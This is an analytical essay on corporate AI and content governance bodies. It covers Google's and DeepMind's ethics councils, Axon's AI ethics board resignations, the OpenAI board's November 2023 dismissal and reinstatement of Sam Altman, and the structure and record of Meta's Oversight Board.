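Bryson believes the members would have tested Google's face recognition policy thoroughly and might even have agreed on what to do. Bryson had spoken to or asked about every member, so the prediction is informed, but nobody can check it because the council held no discussions. The case therefore provides no evidence on whether members would have been more candid in private or whether a published summary would have made them cautious.

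The episode also gives little reason to think that public attention silences advisers. During the row, Floridi wrote that Google should never have asked James to join, and promised to stay and argue for tolerance from inside the council. Bryson publicly defended serving alongside James. Both had secure academic careers outside Google, which probably made it easier to speak.

The case shows that a new body is vulnerable when people know only who its members are. An established body can point to past decisions that critics respect, but Google's council had not yet made any.

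### DeepMind's secret ethics board

Google had already tried a confidential body, the ethics and safety board it agreed to set up when it bought the London AI lab DeepMind in January 2014. The public learned of the agreement through a leak, and DeepMind refused to say who the board's members were or what they discussed. According to a Guardian article reposted as *deep mind* (2018), the newspaper asked about the board several times and received one answer on the record, from DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in January 2016: "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well".

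Three years later, Shead (2019), in *Google Announced An AI Advisory Council*, pointed out that Google was naming the members of its new council while the DeepMind board's membership was still secret.

This board may have been much stronger than the public council. According to Futurism's summary of a report in the magazine 1843, Hassabis and DeepMind's original team, rather than Google, controlled the board, which was one of the safeguards protecting the lab's independence. If so, the board had real authority, but its secrecy kept outsiders from distinguishing it from one that did almost nothing.

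Secrecy also failed to protect DeepMind's plans from those who attended its safety board meeting. *Book review*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, quotes Mallaby's account of the meeting, held at SpaceX, where Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard what DeepMind intended to do. They then used what they had learned against Hassabis, and both backed OpenAI, which became DeepMind's rival. A public membership list might not have prevented this, because OpenAI did not yet exist, but the episode shows that keeping a board secret doesn't make its members trustworthy.

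The terms of Google's purchase of DeepMind are still in dispute. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a 2026 commentary, argues that Google broke one of them when it agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. Neither Google nor DeepMind has published the agreement that created the ethics board, so readers can't check whether such a condition still applied or whether the board had any say.

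### The reviewers who published reports

DeepMind tried a far more open arrangement for its work in medicine. In 2016 it launched DeepMind Health, which worked with Britain's National Health Service, and appointed a panel of public figures as the unit's independent reviewers. The panel, chaired by the former member of Parliament Julian Huppert, published annual reports on the unit's work in 2017 and 2018.

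The reports contained substantive criticism. In the first, the reviewers said that DeepMind's original agreement to process patient records from the Royal Free hospital trust in London was unclear. Britain's data protection regulator had ruled that same week that the trust had broken the law by sharing about 1.6 million records. In the second, the reviewers pressed DeepMind to explain its business model and its relationship with Google's parent company, Alphabet.

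In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the team behind its main hospital app would move to Google, and the review panel's role ended with that reorganization. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relayed the news in April 2019, the month Google closed its advisory council. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported tensions over the panel's power and access to information, and over DeepMind's independence from Google.

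Unlike the secret board, the reviewers published findings that patients, journalists and regulators could read and compare with what DeepMind did next. But the right to publish did not entitle the panel to continue, and Google could leave it with nothing to review by moving a team from one part of the group to another.

### Google DeepMind's councils today

Google merged DeepMind with its Brain research team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which now relies mainly on internal councils. *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a post from April 2025, described two of them. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. Its co-chairs were the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and a senior director of responsibility, Helen King. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of artificial general intelligence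 (AI that can match people across most mental tasks) and recommends safety measures.

Unlike the 2019 council, these councils have a role in the company's procedures. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes how the company handles severe risks, such as a model that could help someone carry out a major cyberattack. The February 2025 version names both councils among the bodies that may review and approve the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. Under the September 2025 version, the company releases a model that has reached such a level only after an appropriate governance body finds that the safety case (a written argument that the risk is acceptable) is adequate.

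Google DeepMind publishes the framework, along with model cards and safety reports that summarize its test results. The November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, for example, compares the model's abilities with the framework's thresholds. Outsiders can therefore see the rules and some of the evidence, but not the councils' minutes, votes or recommendations. They can't tell how often the councils have delayed a model or whether management has ever overruled them.

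The members are also employees whose careers depend on the company. When Google made its 2026 agreement with the Department of War, the public account of an attempt to stop it came from Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned, not from either council.

### Axon's board speaks out

The best test of whether public dissent gives advisers leverage comes from outside the large AI labs. In 2018, Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board whose members included academics, civil liberties advocates and people with policing experience. The board could only advise, but it published reports.

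In its first report, in June 2019, Axon's AI ethics board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. Axon publicly accepted the recommendation and said it would not sell the feature for the time being.

In 2022, Axon asked the board about a small trial of police drones carrying Tasers. The company suggested that officers might use them where they would otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. A few weeks later, on June 2, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced the much larger idea of putting Taser-armed drones in schools to stop mass shootings. A gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, nine days earlier.

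The board had not reviewed the school plan, which also involved constant camera surveillance. The same day, it published a statement criticizing the announcement and disclosing the earlier vote. On June 5, Smith said Axon was pausing the project. Nine members, a large majority of the board, resigned anyway, saying they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner.

Only eight members had voted against the small trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned had not done so. Some members were evidently willing to consider armed drones but not to stay on a board that the company bypassed.

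Smith replied that the announcement was meant to start a conversation and regretted that the members had left before discussing the matter further. Axon later replaced the old board with a new group, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council.

### Did the freedom to speak give advisers leverage?

Publicity probably made a difference at Axon, whose board advised it on armed drones twice within weeks. The board's clear vote in private did not stop Smith from announcing a more ambitious plan, but Axon paused it three days after the board objected in public. Publishing the vote mattered because it showed that Axon's own advisers had rejected even the modest version.

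The comparison is imperfect because the school plan was more extreme than the trial, and civil liberties groups and many others attacked it at the same time. Axon might have retreated even if its board had said nothing. The pause also coincided with the resignations, so it is impossible to separate their effect from that of the board speaking out.

Members of Google's council were also free to speak, and several did, but they had nothing to reveal because they had seen no confidential documents and taken no votes. Axon's advisers had spent years learning about the company's products and could tell the public something it didn't know. An adviser's public dissent seems to carry weight when the adviser has inside knowledge and is free to use it, and when the company needs the trust of the people listening. Axon had a strong reason to care about public trust because it sells to police departments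 that answer to elected officials.

Resigning in protest is also a limited way to exert influence. Most members can do it only once, and those who left Axon gave up their access to its plans. A less drastic method is to publish advice routinely. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quotes Piper's proposal for a better Google board, which would make specific recommendations in public, after which Google would say whether it had followed them and why. Axon's exchange with its board over face recognition in 2019 came close to this, without requiring anyone to resign or exposing who had said what in the meetings.

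A recommendation that a company publicly accepts can lapse once the body that made it is gone. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the ethics board until the resignations and was now an outside critic, warned that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate.

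## Did silence undo the OpenAI board in November 2023?

Unlike Google's and Axon's advisers, who could only object to what management did, OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. By Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving. During those five days, the directors did not tell staff or investors specifically what Altman had done wrong. Their silence is an obvious explanation for their defeat, and evidence that has since come out, much of it in court, makes it possible to test that explanation.

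### What the board could and could not do

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's board governed both. Three of the board's six members were executives: Altman; the president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI (2023) noted in announcing the dismissal that the independent directors held no equity in the company.

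Sutskever and the three independent directors formed a majority of four, enough to remove the chief executive, and no investor could block them. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that a startup's investors normally insist on board seats to reduce their risk. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI but had no seat. The founders wanted a board that could put the mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity ahead of investors' returns.

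The directors had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but they could not order anyone to keep working under a new one or stop Microsoft from hiring people who left.

### Five days in November

The four directors signed the decision on Thursday, November 16. According to a statement by Brockman that Fan and Nguyen cite, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the only member of management besides Sutskever who knew. The board had picked Murati as interim chief executive.

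On Friday, Altman joined a video call from a hotel in Las Vegas. Sutskever told him he had been fired and that the announcement was about to go out. Altman asked how he could help. This account comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which is based on more than 300 interviews, as summarized in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).

In its public statement, the board said a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no example. The Associated Press (2023) asked what the lack of candor was about and got no immediate answer. Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chair but hoped to keep as president, quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed news of three more departures, including that of the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

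Microsoft had received no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that directors had given no clear answers in conversation about their reasons, and called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the board had not acted over malfeasance or over the company's finances, safety or security. He blamed a breakdown in communication. He had ruled out the explanations most likely to win employees over and given no specific reason in their place.

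Others spoke more freely than the board. McCauley later testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Executives also met the board and warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would contradict its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Employees soon heard about the remark. It was one of the few things they learned about the directors' thinking, and it made the directors look indifferent to the company's survival.

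That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says that he opposed the idea, that he recalls the other directors being much more open to it, and that he did not know which side had proposed it. Practical obstacles ended the talks almost at once.

Murati had begun working to bring Altman back. On Sunday, Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch, replaced her, becoming OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

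On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI lab, and OpenAI's staff published a letter to the board. The signatories threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. They also complained that the board had never supplied written evidence, though the leadership team had repeatedly asked for specific facts. Fan and Nguyen give an early count of nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees. Later reports put the total at more than 700 of about 770, or at least 91%.

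Murati signed first, according to 中国企业家杂志, and Sutskever signed too. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board of three: former Twitter chair Bret Taylor, former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats.

### What the directors had known

The details came out slowly. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). Toner made the same point in testimony played in court on May 6, 2026, adding, "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things" (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

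Several complaints concerned the board's ability to oversee safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that at a meeting in the winter of 2022, Altman told directors that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found out that the committee had approved only one. Altman also did not mention a GPT-4 trial that Microsoft had run in India without the committee's approval.

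Another dispute was about Toner's seat on the board. In October 2023, she had co-written a research paper that criticized OpenAI's safety practices and praised Anthropic. OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies* recounts that Altman then tried to have her removed. Toner testified that Altman had told Sutskever that another director thought she should resign, according to Robertson and Lopatto's live coverage of the trial. That director denied saying so.

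Sutskever supplied most of the rest in a 52-page memo to the independent directors, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In a deposition on October 1, 2025, he said he wrote it after the directors, probably through D'Angelo, asked for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati.

The memo's weakness was that Sutskever had checked very little of it. For example, it contained a claim that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had passed this on from a conversation with Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Sutskever also didn't speak to several other people named in the memo. When asked why, he said "it didn't occur to me", and he later said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

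The complaints therefore differ in how well the directors could have backed them up:

| Complaint about Altman | What the directors had to go on |
|---|---|
| Did not tell the board about the launch of ChatGPT | Their own experience |
| Overstated how many GPT-4 enhancements the safety committee had approved | What Altman told them, and what Toner later learned |
| Did not report Microsoft's unapproved test in India | Altman's failure to tell them |
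| Did not make clear that he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Their own surprise on learning of it |
| Misreported a director's view of whether Toner should resign | Sutskever's account and the other director's denial |
| Misled Murati about a colleague's view on a safety review | Murati's screenshots; Sutskever did not ask the colleague |
| Behaved similarly at Y Combinator | A remark that reached Sutskever at third hand |

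Much of this became widely known through *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early funder, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit purpose. At the trial in spring 2026, Toner testified that no single incident had decided the matter and that the directors had seen a pattern in Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). McCauley described a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. In recorded testimony, Murati complained of "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

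These witnesses broadly agree, but they are not independent, because much of what Sutskever told the board came from Murati. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict does not settle whether the witnesses were right either, because the court was deciding whether OpenAI had wronged Musk, not whether the board had good reason to dismiss Altman.

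### The WilmerHale review

The new board did commission an inquiry. On December 8, 2023, a special committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On March 8, 2024, OpenAI published a summary that included two paragraphs of findings.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board's November 17 statement had accurately described the decision and the reasons for it, and that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". However, it found that they had acted in a hurry, without making a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond to their concerns. It judged that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

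That last finding is narrow, because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one, and a board that no longer believes its chief executive may reasonably decide to find another. The summary does not give readers enough information to judge the dismissal for themselves. As Fortune (2024) observed, OpenAI did not explain what had caused the loss of trust or how that loss had led to the dismissal.

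According to the summary, concerns about product safety or security did not prompt the decision. That is compatible with the complaints about safety approvals, because directors can be untroubled by a particular product and still object to being given false information about who approved it. False information is arguably the worse problem for a safety body, which then has reason to doubt everything else it is told.

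It is doubtful whether a fuller document exists. In April 2026, Tech Brew reported, summarizing a New Yorker investigation, that the inquiry had not produced a written report. This is consistent with OpenAI's 2024 account, in which the company said that WilmerHale had briefed the special committee several times but did not mention a report. If the findings were only ever oral, no later director, regulator or court can compare them with the summary. That would be harder to remedy than a decision to keep a written report confidential.

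The review's independence is also open to question. Taylor and Summers had both joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and the staff letter had proposed Taylor by name as a director. A finding that the dismissal was right would have undermined that agreement. This doesn't show that they influenced WilmerHale, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. Publishing the detailed findings would have been the simplest way to address the suspicion.

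### Altman's account and the later board's

Altman testified on May 12, 2026, that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and expressed regret for what he called misunderstandings, according to California Insider. He had earlier said that he did not benefit from the Startup Fund. Some of the episodes may also have innocent explanations. A chief executive who tells two colleagues different things may be lying, changing his mind, or avoiding an argument.

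Altman also has a fair complaint about procedure. The board publicly accused him of dishonesty without first putting the accusations to him. Because it gave no details, people could suspect fraud or a hidden danger in the technology, and OpenAI did not publicly rule these out on the basis of an inquiry until March 2024. The board's silence therefore harmed Altman as well as the board.

The later directors had access to far more evidence than the public did, and announced that they had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. They returned Altman to the board, tightened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. An employee with concerns about a chief executive can use such a hotline instead of passing screenshots to a sympathetic director.

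The new board was not much more forthcoming about the particulars than its predecessor. In a May 2026 letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) said it understood that the new board had created an audit committee to review directors' and officers' potential conflicts of interest, and that OpenAI had disclosed none of the details.

### Secrecy before the decision

The directors had a good reason to keep their plans from Altman. Sutskever sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The episode over Toner's seat gave this fear some basis, and so did the narrow majority of four votes out of six. If Altman had won over one of the four directors, the vote would have been tied.

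Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year and waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which became true only after several directors left. An open discussion would probably have ended with Altman staying and his critics leaving.

Secrecy hurt the board at this stage too. The directors could not sound out Microsoft or the senior researchers, so they did not discover how unpopular the decision would be. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". WilmerHale likewise found that the board had not foreseen that its decision would destabilize the company.

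But secrecy doesn't account for all the poor preparation. The memo suggested people for the board to talk to, and Sutskever could not recall the directors discussing whether to do so. Talking discreetly to two or three of these people would have carried some risk of a leak, but the directors seem never to have weighed the option. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in "board matters".

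### Silence after it

Once Altman knew, the need for surprise no longer justified the board's silence. He was already calling employees, so silence could not stop him from mobilizing support and in practice let him do it unopposed.

Protecting sources was a better reason for silence. A detailed statement would have pointed to Murati, whom the board had just put in charge of the company. She did not want to explain her role as a source to staff. Toner said in a deposition, quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Within days, Murati was leading the effort to reverse the board's decision.

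The directors also faced legal risk, since someone whom a company publicly calls a liar may sue. Trial witnesses accused the board of following bad legal advice, although experts consulted for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) put more weight on poor governance. In any case, the directors had already taken on part of the legal risk by accusing Altman of a lack of candor. They damaged his reputation with that accusation and then withheld the facts that might have justified it.

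A director's duty of confidentiality did not require silence either, because the four directors now made up the entire board and could have agreed to release the facts.

None of these reasons applies to every complaint. The directors could have described the ChatGPT launch, the safety approvals and the Startup Fund in a page, from their own knowledge and without Murati's screenshots. They could still have kept their discussions and the memo private.

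### Would fuller reasons have saved the decision?

Some evidence suggests that an explanation would have helped the board. Nadella and the staff both asked for one and complained of not getting it. Employees who might have accepted a serious charge could not tell whether there was one.

However, the two people in management who knew the reasons best both ended up asking for Altman's return. Sutskever had written the memo, and Murati had supplied most of its evidence. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati said at a conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back (凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report). Both still believed the complaints but had come to think that the dismissal would do more harm than Altman would.

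By Monday, other employees also had to consider what their colleagues would do, as well as what Altman had done. Once most of the staff seemed ready to leave, staying meant working for a nearly empty company. No statement about Altman's candor could have changed that by then. The board would have had to explain its decision on Friday, before the first resignations and the calls about a coup.

Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They were about to sell shares to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. This probably made many of them harder to persuade, though nobody has measured how many signed for that reason. Sutskever had vested shares worth about $4 billion, according to evidence in the Musk case, but he moved against Altman anyway and testified that he was not worried about the equity that weekend.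 However, the attitude of one very rich founder is weak evidence of what several hundred employees were thinking.

Microsoft's offer strengthened the employees' threat to leave but did not start the revolt, since the first resignations came on Friday and the offer on Monday. The offer made leaving nearly risk-free, which turned an angry letter into a credible plan to move the company elsewhere. Nadella testified that he wanted to "hang on to the band" and keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining a competitor. He would have wanted this whatever the board said, but he might have moved more slowly if a director had called him on Thursday with a clear account. Microsoft's reaction was therefore partly a result of the board's secrecy.

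Because the evidence was thin, full disclosure looks worse than selective disclosure. If the directors had published the memo, Lightcap and the others named in it could have disputed the second-hand claims within hours, and readers would have discounted the sound claims too. Even the first-hand complaints might not have persuaded people. Many employees may not have cared that the board heard about ChatGPT late, because it had been a huge success. The employees who signed the staff letter also rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety, so they would have been skeptical of a statement about safety approvals.

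Poor preparation probably did the most damage. The directors had an interim chief executive who would not defend their decision, no understanding with Microsoft, their largest investor, and no explanation ready for why they had fired Sam Altman. Their silence was part of this failure, and a page of first-hand reasons on Friday might have kept some researchers from resigning and given the board a few more days. But the board would probably still have lost without a committed successor and at least neutrality from Microsoft. With more time, it might have won better terms, such as a written report from the inquiry and a promise to publish it.

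## Can a body deliberate in private and explain itself in public?

OpenAI's directors could have explained why they dismissed Altman while keeping their discussions private. Meta's Oversight Board has worked in roughly this way since 2020. It judges content moderation, not the safety of AI models, but AI safety bodies could copy its approach. Its rules, decisions and reasons are public, so outsiders can see where the arrangement works and where it has failed.

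### One case from appeal to response

The Oversight Board's September 2026 decision, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, concerned a deepfake of a local British politician that Meta had left on Facebook. The board overruled Meta because the video contained hate speech against refugees.

Under the bylaws that the Oversight Board (2025) has put online, a standard case proceeds as follows:

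1. A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals has 15 days to apply to the board. Meta can also refer cases itself.
2. A committee of at least three members picks cases by majority vote, looking for important ones that could set a precedent. The full board can overrule its choices.
3. The board's staff assign the case to a panel of five. At least one panelist comes from the region that the post mainly affects, and the assignment is otherwise random. The board does not publish the panelists' names.
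4. The panel receives a statement from the user, the history of the case and Meta's justification. It can put questions to Meta and consult outside experts.
5. The five panelists meet in private. All of them must take part and vote, and nobody can abstain.
6. The panel drafts a decision with its reasons and any dissenting views. Every member of the board can comment on the draft, and a majority can send the case to a new panel.
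7. The board publishes the decision. Meta has seven days to carry it out and 60 days to respond publicly to any recommendations.

Meta sometimes sees a decision about three days early to check it for personal information, but it may not change the substance.

The board can take up to 90 days to select a case, and it aims to decide within 90 days of announcing the selection. That would be far too slow for a company waiting to release a model. In urgent cases, a panel can decide within 30 days without a vote of the full board.

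### Dissent without names

The board's best-known decision shows how it reports disagreement. Facebook had suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. That May, the board upheld the suspension but told Facebook to replace it with a definite penalty within six months. It also recorded that a minority of members, whom it did not name, wanted suspended users to admit wrongdoing before getting their accounts back.

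In its charter, the Oversight Board (2023) gives members' safety and independent judgment as its reasons for keeping panels anonymous. It also says it wants "open and frank deliberations". This is consistent with evidence from the Federal Reserve, whose members dissented less once they knew readers could trace remarks to them. But nobody has tested whether anonymity makes the Oversight Board's members more candid.

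The anonymity is also imperfect. A board of about 20 people drawn from seven world regions has roughly three members per region. Since every standard panel includes someone from the affected region, a reader can narrow one of the five panelists down to a few people, but can't tell how that person voted.

In exchange for this protection, members give up the right to speak for themselves. They may comment on decisions only in joint statements and must refer press inquiries to the board's director. A member who thinks the majority is badly wrong can have the objection published, but cannot argue for it in public as Axon's advisers did. Outsiders can't assess an individual member's record, and members who have fulfilled their contracts have their terms renewed automatically, which makes them more independent but less accountable.

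The bylaws require dissenting views to be printed, but the charter, which outranks the bylaws, lets the board decide whether to include them.

### Binding decisions and optional recommendations

Meta must carry out a case decision unless doing so would break the law. Compliance is fairly easy to check, because the user who complained can see whether the post is still there. But each decision covers only the post under review and identical posts in a similar context, if Meta judges it has the capacity to act on them.

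The Oversight Board influences wider policy through its recommendations, which Meta can reject as long as it responds publicly. The published success rates measure different things, although they look similar. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives the board's own figure, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the company's, and MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* gives a third.

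| Source | Recommendations | Rate | What the rate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | 317 made since 2021 | 74% | Implemented, in progress, or described by Meta as work it already does |
| Meta | 326 answered by the end of 2025 | 80% | Meta has promised to implement them or to explore whether it can |
| MediaPost | More than 300 made from 2020 to 2025 | About 75% | Implemented |

MediaPost's description is too generous if its figure is based on the board's, because the board's figure includes unfinished work. In an appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta listed 89 recommendations by status. It had completed 21, or 24%. Another 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term work and Meta planned no further updates on two. The appendix covers far fewer than the full 326 recommendations, so 24% is not an overall completion rate, but it shows how much counting work in progress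 can raise a headline figure.

According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the board uses its own method, which requires Meta to prove that it has implemented a recommendation. However, in a percentage of recommendations implemented, a minor change to a notification counts as much as a major reform.

Some of the changes were substantial. Meta began labeling AI-generated content in 2024 after the board recommended it. Meta also notified users more often when it removed their posts following a government complaint about local law. Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says that notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year.

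Because the recommendations are public, people can also see when Meta fails to act on them. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta to develop a way to measure whether its election safeguards worked and to share the results. In October 2026, the board complained that Meta still published only broad figures, such as how many accounts it had removed, and had no public measure of effectiveness (Oversight Board, 2026).

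### What the trust protects and what Meta controls

Meta pays for the board through a trust, which owns the company that employs the board's staff and contracts with its members. In Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), the company promised to publish the trust documents before the board had heard a single case, whereas Anthropic's trust agreement stayed private for about three years. Readers can therefore check how independent the board is. The Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) contains the full agreement, which together with the charter and bylaws divides control as follows:

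| | What the documents secure | What they leave to Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Meta cannot take back money it has given to the trust | Whether to give more, which is at its "sole and absolute discretion" |
| Board members | They can lose their seats early only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a decision about content | No direct power to remove them |
| Trustees | They cannot interfere in cases, and sitting board members cannot be trustees | Choosing the trustees and their chair, and making a trustee resign near the end of a term without giving a cause |
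| Rules | Meta needs the consent of two-thirds of the board to remove a power it has granted in the bylaws | A veto over changes to the trust agreement, the charter and the procedure for cases |

Meta's *Oversight Board facts* states that the company can't fire board members. That is true, but the trustees can, and Meta has some influence over them. Trustees receive $200,000 a year, or $220,000 for the chair, adjusted for inflation. After a trustee's first two years, Meta decides every three years whether to keep them. A trustee who wants to stay therefore has a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

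This pressure probably has little effect on individual cases. It matters more for the budget, which the trustees used to control without the board. The board's co-chairs now manage the company that runs the board's operations alongside the trustees, so members have a say in their own funding.

The charter makes case decisions binding, while the trust agreement promises only that Meta "intends" to follow them. The trust agreement takes priority if the two documents conflict, but a court might not see a conflict here.

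### The cross-check affair

A board needs good information to give good reasons. In 2021, the Oversight Board discovered that Facebook (now Meta) had given it incomplete information about cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before the company could remove them.

Facebook referred the Trump case to the board without mentioning cross-check, and brought it up only after the board asked whether Trump's accounts had gone through ordinary moderation. In its decision, the board asked Facebook to explain the system publicly and to report how often it led to mistakes. Facebook replied that cross-check applied to "a small number of decisions" and that reporting the error rates was not feasible.

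In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation based on internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. The documents showed that Facebook's cross-check program had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Facebook had exempted some of them from its normal penalties and let others keep rule-breaking posts up pending a review that often never came.

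The following month, the board said publicly that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming". Facebook accepted that its remark about a small number of decisions could mislead people and asked the board for an advisory opinion on the whole system. In that opinion, published in December 2022, the board concluded that Meta had designed cross-check more to serve its business than to protect human rights. It found that posts under review stayed up for more than five days on average. Meta agreed to follow 26 of the board's 32 recommendations at least in part.

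The board's public criticism therefore had some effect, but only after a leak. Until then, a reader of the Trump decision would have had little reason to suspect that Facebook had misled the board about the scale of cross-check. The board had disclosed that Facebook refused to answer seven of its 46 questions in full. Disclosing refusals is a practice worth copying, but it helps only when a body knows what to ask.

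Meta still has considerable control over what the board learns. Under the current bylaws, it must supply the post, basic facts about the user, the history of the case and its own reasoning. It can refuse further requests if it decides the information is not reasonably required, is protected by lawyer-client privilege, or would raise legal, privacy or safety concerns. The bylaws do not provide for outside review of a refusal. If an AI company had the same discretion over test results, its safety committee could publish honest, carefully argued reasons for releasing a dangerous model. The committee would need an enforceable right to see the results and question the staff who produced them.

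Cross-check came up again in October 2026, when Meta wrongly removed the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump. The board's co-chairs said it was "unclear" why the movement's accounts had not been in cross-check, which should have ensured that a person reviewed the removal first. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches. The co-chairs were making a statement, not deciding a case, so the board may not have formally asked Meta for an explanation. Still, five years after the cross-check affair, the board's leaders could not say how the system had treated a major political movement weeks before an election.

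### The changes of January 2025

Meta can also change its rules without asking the board. On January 7, 2025, it announced that Community Notes, which users write, would replace its US fact-checking program, in which outside organizations rated posts for accuracy. Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful speech about subjects such as immigration and gender, and said its automated systems would focus on the most serious violations. It had not requested an advisory opinion on any of these changes.

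The board's first response was mild, welcoming Meta's plan to revise fact-checking and saying it wanted to work with the company on the details. It was much more critical in April 2025, when it said in a group of case decisions that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had not said publicly whether it had first studied their effects on human rights. It called on Meta to assess the possible harm.

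Later that year, Meta did ask for advice about introducing Community Notes in other countries. According to Turner, it asked which factors it should consider. Meta had already chosen Community Notes over fact-checkers in the United States. When the board gave its opinion in March 2026, CNET reported that Community Notes did not appear to be an effective substitute for fact-checking, according to the summary in finanzen.at's *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board* (2026).

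Meta broke no rule by acting alone, because the board advises on general policy only when Meta asks or when a case raises the issue. An AI company could likewise let its safety body rule on individual models while management decides how much risk is acceptable. The body might then publish excellent reasons for its rulings without having helped set the standards it applies.

### Funding, membership and AI work in 2026

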